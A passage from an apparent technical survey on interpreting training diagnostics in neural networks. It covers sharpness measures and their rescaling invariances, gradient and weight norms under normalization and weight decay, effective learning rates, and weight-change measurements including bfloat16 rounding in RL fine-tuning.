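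Other researchers had made the CLIP models by taking one network trained on images and captions and fine-tuning it on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness was a poor predictor of the models' errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On altered or unusual pictures, flatter models generally did worse, and the correlation between sharpness and error was as low as −0.58 for one collection. Andriushchenko and colleagues think the learning rate is the likely reason. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima, but they also moved the models further from CLIP's original features, which work well on unusual pictures.

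The BERT models are language models fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed and had very similar MNLI errors, which left little variation to predict, so the value of 0.04 is weak evidence. A harder test called HANS is more informative because errors on one part of it ranged from about 45% to 95%. The correlations with worst-case sharpness on that part were still slightly negative.

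The CIFAR-10 experiments included only networks with a training error of 1% or less. This restriction matters because the usual link between worst-case sharpness and curvature holds only near a minimum. Elsewhere, the slope of the loss has a larger effect than its curvature for small steps, so worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the size of the gradient.

For the ResNets, ordinary worst-case sharpness, with no rescaling, had a correlation of about 0.30 with test error. Rescaling by the weights changed the correlation to −0.36, and adding logit normalization brought it back to 0.30. Removing only the weight-scale confound therefore made sharpness a worse predictor of test error for these networks, and using both normalizations was no improvement over ordinary sharpness.

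Even the sign of the correlation depended on the step size ρ, so a researcher who tested only one value could have reported either a positive or a negative correlation. As ρ rose from 0.001 to 0.008, the correlation rose from −0.36 to 0.26 without logit normalization and fell from 0.30 to −0.04 with it.

Within groups of ResNets that shared the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter networks generalized better. Pooling the groups hid this because augmentation's effects on sharpness and test error didn't match. Vision transformers showed no strong positive relation between sharpness and test error even within groups, and networks with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness. In both architectures, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, so it may predict generalization where high learning rates improve it but not where they worsen it.

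### The right rescaling depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyzed a diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. It has two weights, u_i and v_i, for each input x_i, and its prediction is the sum of u_iv_ix_i. Only the products β_i = u_iv_i affect the prediction. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is proportional to the sum of u_i² + v_i² over all inputs. As in the two-weight example, multiplying u_i by a constant and dividing v_i by the same constant changes the trace but not the prediction.

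Several ways of rescaling the steps remove that dependence, but they give different measures. With one choice, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |β_i| and worst-case sharpness to the largest |β_i|. Rescaling by the weights, as in the earlier tests, gives the sum of the β_i² and the largest β_i².

Compare the solutions β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

| Measure | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Flatter solution |
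|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sizes | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Largest size | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 1 | Tie |

All three measures are invariant to rescaling, but they rank the solutions differently by flatness. If only a few inputs matter, the solution with one large entry is likely to generalize better, so the sum of sizes is the measure to use. If every input matters a little, the largest size is more suitable. In 200 networks trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, average-case sharpness with the right rescaling correlated with test loss at about 0.8.

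Choosing among invariant measures therefore requires knowing something about the data.

### A larger symmetry in attention

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argued that the 2023 tests had failed on transformers because elementwise rescaling misses most of the symmetry in attention. If G is a head's query matrix and H its key matrix, multiplying G by any invertible matrix A and H by the inverse of Aᵀ doesn't change their product GHᵀ, so the head's output stays the same. A can scale one matrix up and the other down, but it can also rotate or mix their columns.

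Rescaling elementwise by the weights can create a false difference in sharpness. For example, let the query and key both be (1, 0), and let the loss be ½(q·k − 1)². Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves their dot product at 1. The largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian is 2 before and after the rotation, but with the rescaling it drops from 2 to 1.

Da Silva and colleagues instead treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point, and they measure sharpness in the space of these points. This takes three changes to adaptive sharpness. They measure the size of a step relative to whole matrices rather than single entries. One of their two definitions of squared length is

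tr[(GᵀG)⁻¹ ΔGᵀΔG] + tr[(HᵀH)⁻¹ ΔHᵀΔH]

where ΔG and ΔH are the changes to the two matrices and tr is the trace. Multiplying by A leaves this length the same. They also remove any part of a step that only moves between equivalent settings. Finally, they follow geodesics, the curved counterparts of straight lines in this space.

If G and H are single numbers, the formula reduces to the relative step of adaptive sharpness, but along the geodesic a relative step of ρ multiplies a weight by e^ρ instead of 1 + ρ. For full matrices, no exact formula is known for the geodesics under either definition of length, so the researchers approximate them. Keeping only the first term of the approximation gives adaptive sharpness again.

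*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar approach to networks with one hidden layer, whose units can be reordered as well as rescaled. Reordering does not change sharpness, because it only permutes the rows and columns of the Hessian, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

Geodesic sharpness gave stronger correlations than adaptive sharpness in all three of da Silva and colleagues' tests. The two geodesic columns are for their two definitions of length.

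| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first definition | Geodesic, second definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The MNLI correlations are modest but probably not due to chance. With 35 independent models and no real relation, the Kendall correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.12.

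### What the opposite signs mean

In these tests, too, a positive correlation means that flatter networks generalize better. But Da Silva and colleagues measured generalization by the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error, while the main 2023 results are based on test error alone.

The ImageNet result therefore contradicts the claim that flat minima generalize better. A correlation of −0.71 means that the flatter model had the larger gap in about 85% of pairs of CLIP models. On MNLI, the correlation was 0.38, so the flatter model had the smaller gap in about 69% of pairs.

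We can use −0.71 as a strong prediction only if we know the sign in advance, and at present the only way to find the sign is to test similar models on held-out data. Da Silva and colleagues accept that this limits the measure as a predictive tool.

A natural explanation for the negative sign in the diagonal networks is that the true solution was sparse. Concentrating weight on a few inputs therefore improves generalization, but it also increases worst-case sharpness, which grows with the largest coefficient.

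The negative correlation for the CLIP models may arise partly because poorly fitted models can combine high sharpness with small generalization gaps. A model with 20% training error and 30% test error has a smaller gap than one with 5% and 25%, even though its test error is higher. A model that has not fully fitted its training data may also have a sizable gradient, which raises worst-case sharpness regardless of curvature. Comparing only models with similar training errors would test this explanation.

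The gap may not fully explain why adaptive sharpness scored −0.41 here and between 0.04 and 0.20 on the same pool of CLIP models in 2023, because Andriushchenko and colleagues reported similar trends for the gap and for test error. The two studies also limited the steps differently. Da Silva and colleagues bounded the Euclidean length of the relative step, while the 2023 study bounded the change in each weight.

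The stronger correlations suggest that differences that don't affect the function had obscured a relation between sharpness and generalization. They don't show that flatness helps generalization, and in the ImageNet case, removing those differences strengthened the evidence against that claim.

### Newer measures and benchmarks

No normalized measure of sharpness yet predicts generalization across settings, though recent ones do well in some. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide out the total curvature altogether. They take the Hessian of a single layer, divide each eigenvalue λ_i by the trace, and measure how unevenly the resulting shares p_i are spread. Their measure is the negative of the Rényi entropy,

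−(1/(1 − α)) log Σ p_i^α

where α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much the largest shares count. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so the shares stay the same. A layer with eigenvalues of 1000, 1000 and 1000 counts as flatter than one with 8, 1 and 1, because its curvature is perfectly even.

The invariance doesn't extend to rescaling one unit in a layer. Suppose two units each contribute one eigenvalue of 1. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the eigenvalues to 0.01 and 1. Their shares of the total change from 50% each to about 1% and 99%, although the function is the same.

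Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on ResNets and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. It correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the trace, adaptive sharpness and several other measures did. However, they tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which makes the result look stronger than it is. They also give a rule for choosing α from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, and the best value agreed with it in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would use that rule to set α in advance on new networks.

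They also used an approximation of the measure as a penalty during training. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised the accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet from 72.60% to 75.71%, compared with 75.20% for a method based on adaptive sharpness. The improvement is useful but doesn't establish that the measure predicts generalization. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that a penalty can improve training without explaining why some trained networks generalize better than others. Weight decay, for example, often helps even though rescaling can change the norm of the weights without changing the function.

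Cheng and colleagues combined adaptive sharpness with a measure of network complexity. They looked at pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. If neither measure helped predict the gap, this would happen about half the time.

To compute the function norm, one of their measures of complexity, Cheng and colleagues subtract the mean logit for each input and take the Frobenius norm of the result over a reference set of inputs. Apart from a constant, this norm combines the same standard deviations that logit normalization divides by. They therefore keep the size of the logits as a separate predictor instead of dividing it out.

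The combination worked well in most of their tests. With average-case sharpness and the function norm, the expected order failed in only 1.5% of the relevant pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, and in 2.1% when they pooled four architectures. Replacing the function norm with the weight norm raised the pooled figure to 29.9%. The exception was a WideResNet without batch normalization, where even the best of the 16 combinations they tried failed in 27.7% of pairs.

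The size of the perturbation also mattered. For a VGG network without batch normalization, pairing the weight norm with the trace of the rescaled Hessian gave a failure rate of 61.0%. The rate fell to 3.0% when the trace was replaced with the average rise in loss under noise half as large as each weight. But large noise isn't enough by itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues had tried noise 40% as large as each weight on their CIFAR-10 ResNets, without a second predictor, and the resulting measure had a correlation of −0.31 with test error.

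Some of this success may come from how Cheng and colleagues define the gap, as test loss minus training loss. Larger logits increase the loss on misclassified examples. If the wrong class's logit leads by 2, the cross-entropy loss is 2.1, and making the logits five times larger raises it to 10. The loss on correctly classified training examples falls. Multiplying the last layer's weights by five would therefore increase both the function norm and the gap without changing any predicted class. Repeating the analysis with test error would show how much of the result reflects accuracy and how much reflects overconfidence.

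*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sharpness can pick, from many training runs, the one whose accuracy drops least between the training images and corrupted test images. Each choice is scored from 0 for the best run to 1 for the worst. A version of sharpness that takes weight size into account scored 0.132, slightly better than ordinary sharpness at 0.144 and accuracy on clean validation images at 0.178. Random choice scored 0.394.

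The uncertainty ranges of the first three overlap, so sharpness has no clear advantage over checking validation accuracy. The benchmark also covers only three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, and the main ranking leaves out runs with a training loss above 0.01. In one architecture examined in detail, many of the measures ranked runs fairly reliably when only weight decay differed, but did little better than chance when only the learning rate differed.

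## Gradient size when the network ignores the size of its weights

If a layer's weights feed into a normalization layer, the length of their gradient depends partly on the size of the weights, even though the network's output doesn't. Teams that train large models usually log gradient length throughout the run. A falling curve can indicate convergence, because the gradient is zero at a minimum, and a rising or spiking curve can indicate instability, but changes in the size of the weights also affect the curve.

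### From scale invariance to the effective learning rate

Let w be the weights of such a layer and L the loss, with the rest of the network held fixed. For every positive number c,

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient, and therefore

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

When the loss doesn't depend on the size of the weights, L(cw) = L(w) for any c > 0. Differentiating with respect to w shows that multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c without changing its direction. Differentiating again shows that curvature scales as 1/c². Differentiating the same equation with respect to c, at c = 1, gives w·∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights.

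Plain gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with w − η∇L(w). Only the direction u = w/‖w‖ affects the output, so we can divide the new weights by ‖w‖. Since ∇L(w) = ∇L(u)/‖w‖, this gives

u − (η/‖w‖²)∇L(u)

A gradient step with learning rate η changes the direction of the weights w exactly as a step with learning rate η/‖w‖² would if the weights had length 1. Researchers call η/‖w‖² the effective learning rate. The length is squared because longer weights have a smaller gradient and because a step of a given length turns longer weights less.

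Suppose the weights are w = (3, 4) and the gradient of the loss is (0.8, −0.6). Doubling the weights to (6, 8) leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the gradient to (0.4, −0.3).

| | w = (3, 4) | w = (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 5 | 10 |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effective learning rate | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Angle turned in one step | 5.7° | 1.4° |
| Gradient norm times weight norm | 5 | 5 |
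| Gradient norm divided by weight norm | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared norm of the weights after a step as ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖². Without weight decay, this norm can only grow, which lowers the effective learning rate.

Adam and similar optimizers divide the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the length of their steps hardly depends on ‖w‖. This removes one of the two factors of ‖w‖ from the effective rate, making it proportional to η/‖w‖. For example, suppose the weights start with length 1, η is constant, and every step has length 0.1 and is at right angles to the current weights. After 10,000 steps, the squared length of the weights is 1 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 101. The weights are then about ten times as long as at the start, and the effective rate is about a tenth of its initial value.

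Most optimizers also use momentum, which averages recent gradients, so their updates needn't be at right angles to the current weights. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, therefore worked with the angle Δφ between successive weights. For an update U whose cosine similarity to the weights W is a, and weight decay of strength λ,

tan Δφ = η‖U‖√(1 − a²) / ((1 − ηλ)‖W‖ − ηa‖U‖)

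They tracked these quantities while training with Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices. The cosine a changed a lot at first and then settled. After that, the weight norm and the learning-rate schedule accounted for most of the change in the effective rate. With a constant learning rate, the effective rate fell quickly as the weights grew.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether this affected learning. MuonH, a variant of Muon that fixes the norms of the weights and updates, learned more slowly than ordinary Muon at first but later overtook it. They reproduced part of this pattern by setting one optimizer's learning rate at every step to match the other's effective rate.

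### Reading a gradient-norm curve

If the weight norm doubles during a run and nothing else changes, the gradient norm halves, even though the loss is just as steep as before with respect to the direction of the weights. The smaller gradient norm can therefore be mistaken for progress towards a minimum. Multiplying the gradient norm by the weight norm corrects for this by giving the gradient norm at unit weight length. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues, 2021) calls this quantity the effective gradient norm.

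Dividing the gradient norm by the weight norm, rather than multiplying the two, helps judge the speed of learning. In plain gradient descent without weight decay, the learning rate η times this ratio is the tangent of the angle through which the next step turns the weights. If both the product and the ratio are falling, the loss may be flattening. If the ratio falls while the product stays steady, the weights are growing, and each step at the same learning rate turns them less. These corrections work best layer by layer, because a single gradient norm for the whole network mixes layers whose weights may have grown by different amounts.

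Shrinking weights have the opposite effect and can make a gradient curve look unstable. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a report on training a language model for finance, describes a run whose gradient norm rose steadily after about 12,000 steps, with occasional spikes. The developers believed this was causing their problems with validation loss. They restarted from earlier checkpoints, cut the peak learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00008 and then 0.00006, and lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3. While investigating, they found that weight decay was mistakenly shrinking the multipliers inside the normalization layers.

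The developers' diagnosis was reasonable, since some of the jumps in the two curves coincided. But a gradient norm can rise because the loss is steeper or because the weights are smaller, and the norm alone doesn't show which. For a later run, the developers also plotted the weight norms of individual components. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) still treats persistent growth in the gradient norm as a warning sign, and considers it alongside the loss curves. This helps separate harmless spikes from damaging ones, but it doesn't show whether the weights have changed size.

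### Growing weights that slow learning

A falling effective learning rate may be desirable near the end of an ordinary training run, but it is a problem for a network that has to keep learning new things. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained the network to memorize random labels for the images, then drew new random labels and continued training, 500 times in all.

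With layer normalization, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later tasks fell. The researchers then repeated the experiment but scaled the weights back to their initial norm after every task. Rescaling doesn't change the function that a scale-invariant network computes, yet the network kept learning about as well as a newly initialized one, even after hundreds of tasks. The weight norm was therefore a cause of the slowdown.

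The small gradients would have been easy to misread on their own. An otherwise identical network without normalization also got worse as its weights grew, but its gradients became larger.

Lyle and colleagues turned the repair into a method called Normalize-and-Project. It puts a normalization layer before each nonlinearity and periodically rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm, so that the effective learning rate matches the one in the settings. In game-playing agents, rescaling every 1,000 steps worked almost as well as rescaling every step.

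They tried the method on Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns Atari games by trial and error. In many games, the agent did worse with a constant effective rate than when its weights were allowed to grow. The growth had been acting as a hidden learning-rate schedule that the agent needed. An explicit schedule, in which the learning rate fell linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, restored the lost performance. With an optimizer like Adam, sixtyfold growth in the weights would reduce the effective rate by about the same factor. Across 57 games, the method with this schedule outperformed standard Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalization and the constant-rate version.

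In a harder test, Lyle and colleagues had each agent play ten games in turn, for 20 million frames per game, and then go through all ten again. They reset the optimizer at each change of game but kept the weights. In the second round, the agent with rescaled weights learned about as well as a newly initialized network, while standard Rainbow did poorly on every game. An agent with layer normalization but no rescaling did worse than the full method.

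The method made less difference on fixed datasets.

| Test | Baseline | Normalization only | Normalize-and-Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 94.65% | 94.47% | 94.64% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.08% | 77.45% | 77.26% |
| Accuracy per token, C4 web text | 44.8% | 44.9% | 45.7% |

On ImageNet, fixing the weight norm lost about half of the gain from the extra normalization layers, but the 400-million-parameter language model benefited from fixing the norm. Weight growth is therefore not a defect in itself, but it makes the configured learning rate a poor measure of how fast the network is learning.

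### Shrinking weights that destabilize training

Weight decay shrinks the weights while gradient steps grow them, and which effect is stronger can alternate during training. Lobacheva and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data, with batch normalization, weight decay and a constant learning rate. In their simplest experiments, they made all the trained weights scale-invariant and left out momentum and data augmentation. The training loss repeatedly fell close to zero and then shot up.

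Each cycle starts with a high loss and large gradients, which increase the size of the weights faster than weight decay reduces it. Once the network fits its training data, the gradients become small and weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate. Eventually the steps become large enough to push the network out of the low-loss region. The gradients then grow again and quickly enlarge the weights, which lowers the effective learning rate again.

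During the second of these stages, the loss is near zero and the gradients are small, so training looks as if it has converged. The angle between successive weights gives a better warning that the loss will jump. In a run that Lobacheva and colleagues examined step by step, the cosine distance between successive weights (1 minus their cosine similarity) grew throughout the second half of this stage, before the loss jumped.

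To check that the changing weight norm caused the cycles, they rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after every step, and the cycles disappeared. In a run that normally destabilized at epoch 200, fixing the norm at epoch 150 also prevented the cycles. Fixing it at epoch 180 was too late to prevent one rise in the loss, but no others followed.

Early in training, test error fell after each episode of instability and ended up lower than in the runs with a fixed norm. The cycles persisted with momentum, with data augmentation, and when weights that aren't scale-invariant were also trained. People rarely see these cycles because they require a near-zero training loss and many epochs, and the usual learning-rate schedules interrupt them.

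Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derive how small the weights can get before this kind of trouble begins. Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only while η times the largest curvature is at most 2. If the curvature is ρ when the weights have length 1, it is ρ/‖w‖² at length ‖w‖, so stability requires

‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 80, for example, the weights must have a length of at least 2. In small networks, spikes in the loss coincided with sustained falls below a related threshold based on the curvature along the gradient. The researchers filtered out brief dips, so the threshold doesn't predict spikes exactly.

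Stronger weight decay also made spikes more frequent in a transformer with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Turning weight decay off in its feed-forward layers made the spikes rarer and lowered the loss. The settings tested were 0, 0.5 and 1, and the last two are much stronger than the 0.1 that Lyle and colleagues used for their language model. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it causes spikes in ordinary runs.

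### Why gradients grow late in training

Ordinary weight decay can still produce a misleading gradient curve without any instability. In long language-model runs, the gradient norm often climbs near the end, just when the learning rate is lowest. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, traces this to the balance between weight decay and gradient steps. With weight decay of strength λ, each update first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Their norm stays constant if

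‖w‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

Dropping the tiny term in (ηλ)² and rearranging gives

‖∇L(w)‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

As the schedule lowers η towards zero, the ratio on the right rises. If the effective gradient norm stays the same, the weights must shrink and the gradient must grow. In plain gradient descent, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth would eventually halve the weights and double the gradient. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, cutting it to a quarter would do the same. In practice, the weights don't shrink this far, because a low learning rate also slows the decay.

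Defazio first checked the formula on ResNet-50 with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, for which it predicts a ratio of √0.002, or about 0.045. The layers started with different ratios, but all soon converged to the predicted value and stayed there. In a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show this increase.

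According to the formula, lowering the weight decay λ in proportion to the learning rate η should also prevent the late rise, because it keeps λ/η, and so the target ratio, constant. The corrected optimizer, AdamC, removed most of the late rise in the language model, kept the weight norm much steadier and reached a lower loss, even though Defazio tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. In ResNet-50, the correction removed the sharp rise at the end but not a slower, unexplained rise over the whole run.

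The late rise is therefore poor evidence that the loss has become steeper, but the lower loss with AdamC suggests that the rise isn't harmless. One likely reason is that shrinking weights partly offset the decay in the learning rate. At equilibrium, cutting the learning rate to a quarter cuts the effective rate only to a half. If the weight norm stays constant, the effective rate falls in proportion to the learning rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a similar analysis of AdamC, in which the equilibrium weight norm depends on the peak learning rate and the weight decay but not on the current stage of the schedule.

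*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives separate evidence that weight decay is involved. Gradient curves were typically flatter and lower without weight decay than with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.5, and at 0.5 the gradients rose sharply near the end of training.

It is less certain that the part of each update at right angles to the weights drives the growth in weight norm. Defazio's derivation assumes that each layer feeds directly into a normalization layer, which isn't true of most layers in a transformer. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, trained a vision transformer with AdamW and, after every update, removed the growth in weight norm that came from this part. The weight norm hardly changed, though it should have changed a lot if this part drove the growth. Accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW.

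Momentum probably explains this. Each new update partly repeats earlier ones, which the weights already contain, so it adds to the weights' length directly. In Chou's formula for a related optimizer, this overlap accounts for 18/19 of the growth when each new gradient makes up 10% of the running average. Chou gets the same correction to weight decay by assuming only that updates become independent of much earlier weights, so the case for AdamC doesn't depend on exact scale invariance.

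A gradient can also grow because of where the optimizer computes it. Schedule-Free training uses a running average of past weights in place of a falling learning rate, and computes most of its gradients close to that average. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), Defazio points out that averaging points on a sphere gives a point inside it, so the averaged weights have a smaller norm and larger gradients. With weight decay of 0.05, the gradient norm more than doubled during training. Dividing the step size by a smoothed gradient norm kept the weight norm stable and matched the best loss from the earlier method, which had relied on very weak weight decay. The gradient norm can stand in for the weight norm here only while the effective gradient norm stays roughly constant.

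### When the discarded length matters

In these cases, the size of the weights makes the gradient harder to interpret. A diagnostic can also mislead by leaving size out, as happens in self-supervised learning. In one common form, a network is given two altered copies of the same image and trained to produce similar embeddings (output vectors) for them. The loss depends only on the cosine similarity of the embeddings, so the earlier derivation applies with an embedding z in place of the weights.

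Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, worked out the consequences. If φ is the angle between the two embeddings, the gradient of their cosine has length sin φ/‖z‖. When both have length r, one step of gradient descent on the embeddings with learning rate η raises their cosine by less than

2η sin²φ / r²

Doubling the length cuts this limit to a quarter. Two pairs of embeddings can therefore have the same cosine, and so the same loss, while one pair can improve only a fraction as fast. A plot of cosine similarity wouldn't show the difference.

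In a simulation with a moderate penalty on embedding length, pairs of embeddings that started at length 1 took 64 steps to converge, those that started at length 4 took 526, and those that started at length 7 took 1,080. The number of steps grew less than quadratically with starting length, presumably because the penalty shortened the embeddings during training.

Draganov and colleagues divided all the initial weights of real networks by a constant to make the embeddings shorter. With SimSiam, a method that only pulls matching images together, dividing by 9 raised accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 62.0% to 67.2%. The gain can't be attributed to shorter embeddings alone, because smaller weights also have a higher effective learning rate wherever they feed into normalization layers.

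A cleaner intervention multiplies each example's gradient by the length of its embedding and leaves the weights and outputs alone. With SimCLR, which pushes the embeddings of different images apart, this raised accuracy from 24.3% to 29.1% on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. The researchers also had to change the learning-rate schedule, and training failed to converge on the 100-class version of ImageNet or with methods like SimSiam.

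Embeddings were also longer for images that were more familiar to the network. After SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, embeddings of new CIFAR-10 images were on average 93% as long as those of the training images, while embeddings of CIFAR-100 images were 42% as long. Images with longer embeddings were easier to classify, and people agreed more often about what those images showed. Normalizing the embeddings to length 1 removes this information.

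Embedding length is still an imperfect measure of confidence, because the embeddings of common kinds of input get more updates and so have more chances to grow. In a simulation where four classes made up about a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the data, the more common classes ended up with longer embeddings. An image may therefore have a short embedding because its class is rare rather than because it is hard to recognize.

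## How far the weights moved: the choice of norm and the limit of rounding

A gradient norm describes one moment of training. To see what a whole run did, researchers compare a weight matrix at the end, W, with the same matrix at the start, W₀, and often report the relative change

‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖

For very wide networks, the choice of norm affects whether a small measured change in the weights means that training barely changed the network. For language models trained with reinforcement learning, a similar claim depends on how small a change must be to count as no change.

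### Lazy training in wide networks

By 2018, several theoretical papers had found that networks with very many weights could fit their training data perfectly while their weights hardly moved. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) called this lazy training. A lazily trained network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, so its hidden activations hardly change and it doesn't learn new features.

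Lazy training does occur, but *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) showed that a small relative weight change isn't enough to diagnose it. If a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/10,000, the squares of its 100 million entries add up to about 10,000, so its Frobenius norm is about 100. Its spectral norm is roughly the standard deviation of its entries times the sum of the square roots of its two dimensions, or 0.01 × (100 + 100) = 2.

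A rank-one update is a matrix that responds to only one input direction, and its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. If both norms are 1, adding the update to the weights is a 1% change by the Frobenius norm and a 50% change by the spectral norm.

The random matrix turns an input vector of length 1 into an output of length about 1. If the input lies along the direction to which the update responds, the update adds another vector of length 1, so the output changes by about 100%. The spectral figure underestimates this change in activations by a factor of two, and the Frobenius figure by a factor of 100.

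Training tends to produce exactly this kind of input. For a single example, a gradient step changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η g hᵀ

where h is the input to the layer and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The update responds only to the direction of h, the input that caused it. A batch averages many such updates, which could in principle spread them over many directions. Yang and colleagues checked this with the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which gives a rough count of the directions that matter. In layers 300 units wide, the stable rank of an update stayed below 10 even for large batches, and the updates remained well aligned with the inputs.

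The Frobenius figure gives the right output change for inputs unrelated to the update. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.01 with the update's direction, so the output changes by about 1%. The Frobenius norm also works for changes that resemble random noise, because noise with entries 1% as large as the weights is a 1% change by either norm. It is also the natural measure of how far the weights have turned, which is what the effective learning rate describes.

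Yang and colleagues tested the argument on three-layer networks with widths from 16 to 4,096, trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. They used two recipes for setting the initial weights and learning rates. Maximal update parametrization aims for the same relative change in activations at every width. With this recipe, the relative changes in the activations and in the weights, measured in the spectral norm, were roughly constant across widths, but the relative change in the weights measured in the Frobenius norm fell as the networks got wider. With neural tangent parametrization, which leads to lazy training, the activation and spectral changes both fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width, or about sixteenfold from the narrowest network to the widest.

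By their scaling argument, the relative Frobenius change should fall as width grows under both recipes, but faster under the lazy one. A falling curve is therefore poor evidence of lazy training. Measuring the activations directly revealed a real change that dividing by the Frobenius norm had hidden. The networks were small, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons between large models. A 10% Frobenius change at width 100 and a 1% change at width 10,000 can alter the activations equally.

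### The small subnetwork in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training. The model typically generates answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models from before and after this stage, covering ten models and seven algorithms, including some that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

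Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork, and conjectured that the main reason is training on text close to what the model already produces.

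Their appendix repeats the count with smaller tolerances.

| Model | Algorithm | Changed by more than 10⁻⁵ | Changed by more than 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 10.9% | 40.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |

The tolerance made the Eurus subnetwork look seven times smaller but had little effect on DeepSeek Math's. Even with the strictest tolerance, more than half the weights in each model appear unchanged.

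### How bfloat16 hides small changes

All these models are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. It therefore has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, and the gaps between values are wider for larger numbers. For example, the next value after 0.010010 is 0.010071, so a weight stored as 0.010010 has to grow by more than 0.0000305, or 0.30%, before it rounds up. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Path Not Taken* that this threshold is always between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

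Steps in reinforcement learning are often much smaller. With a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about that amount per step. In the example, ten steps in the same direction would leave the stored value unchanged, and the eleventh would change it.

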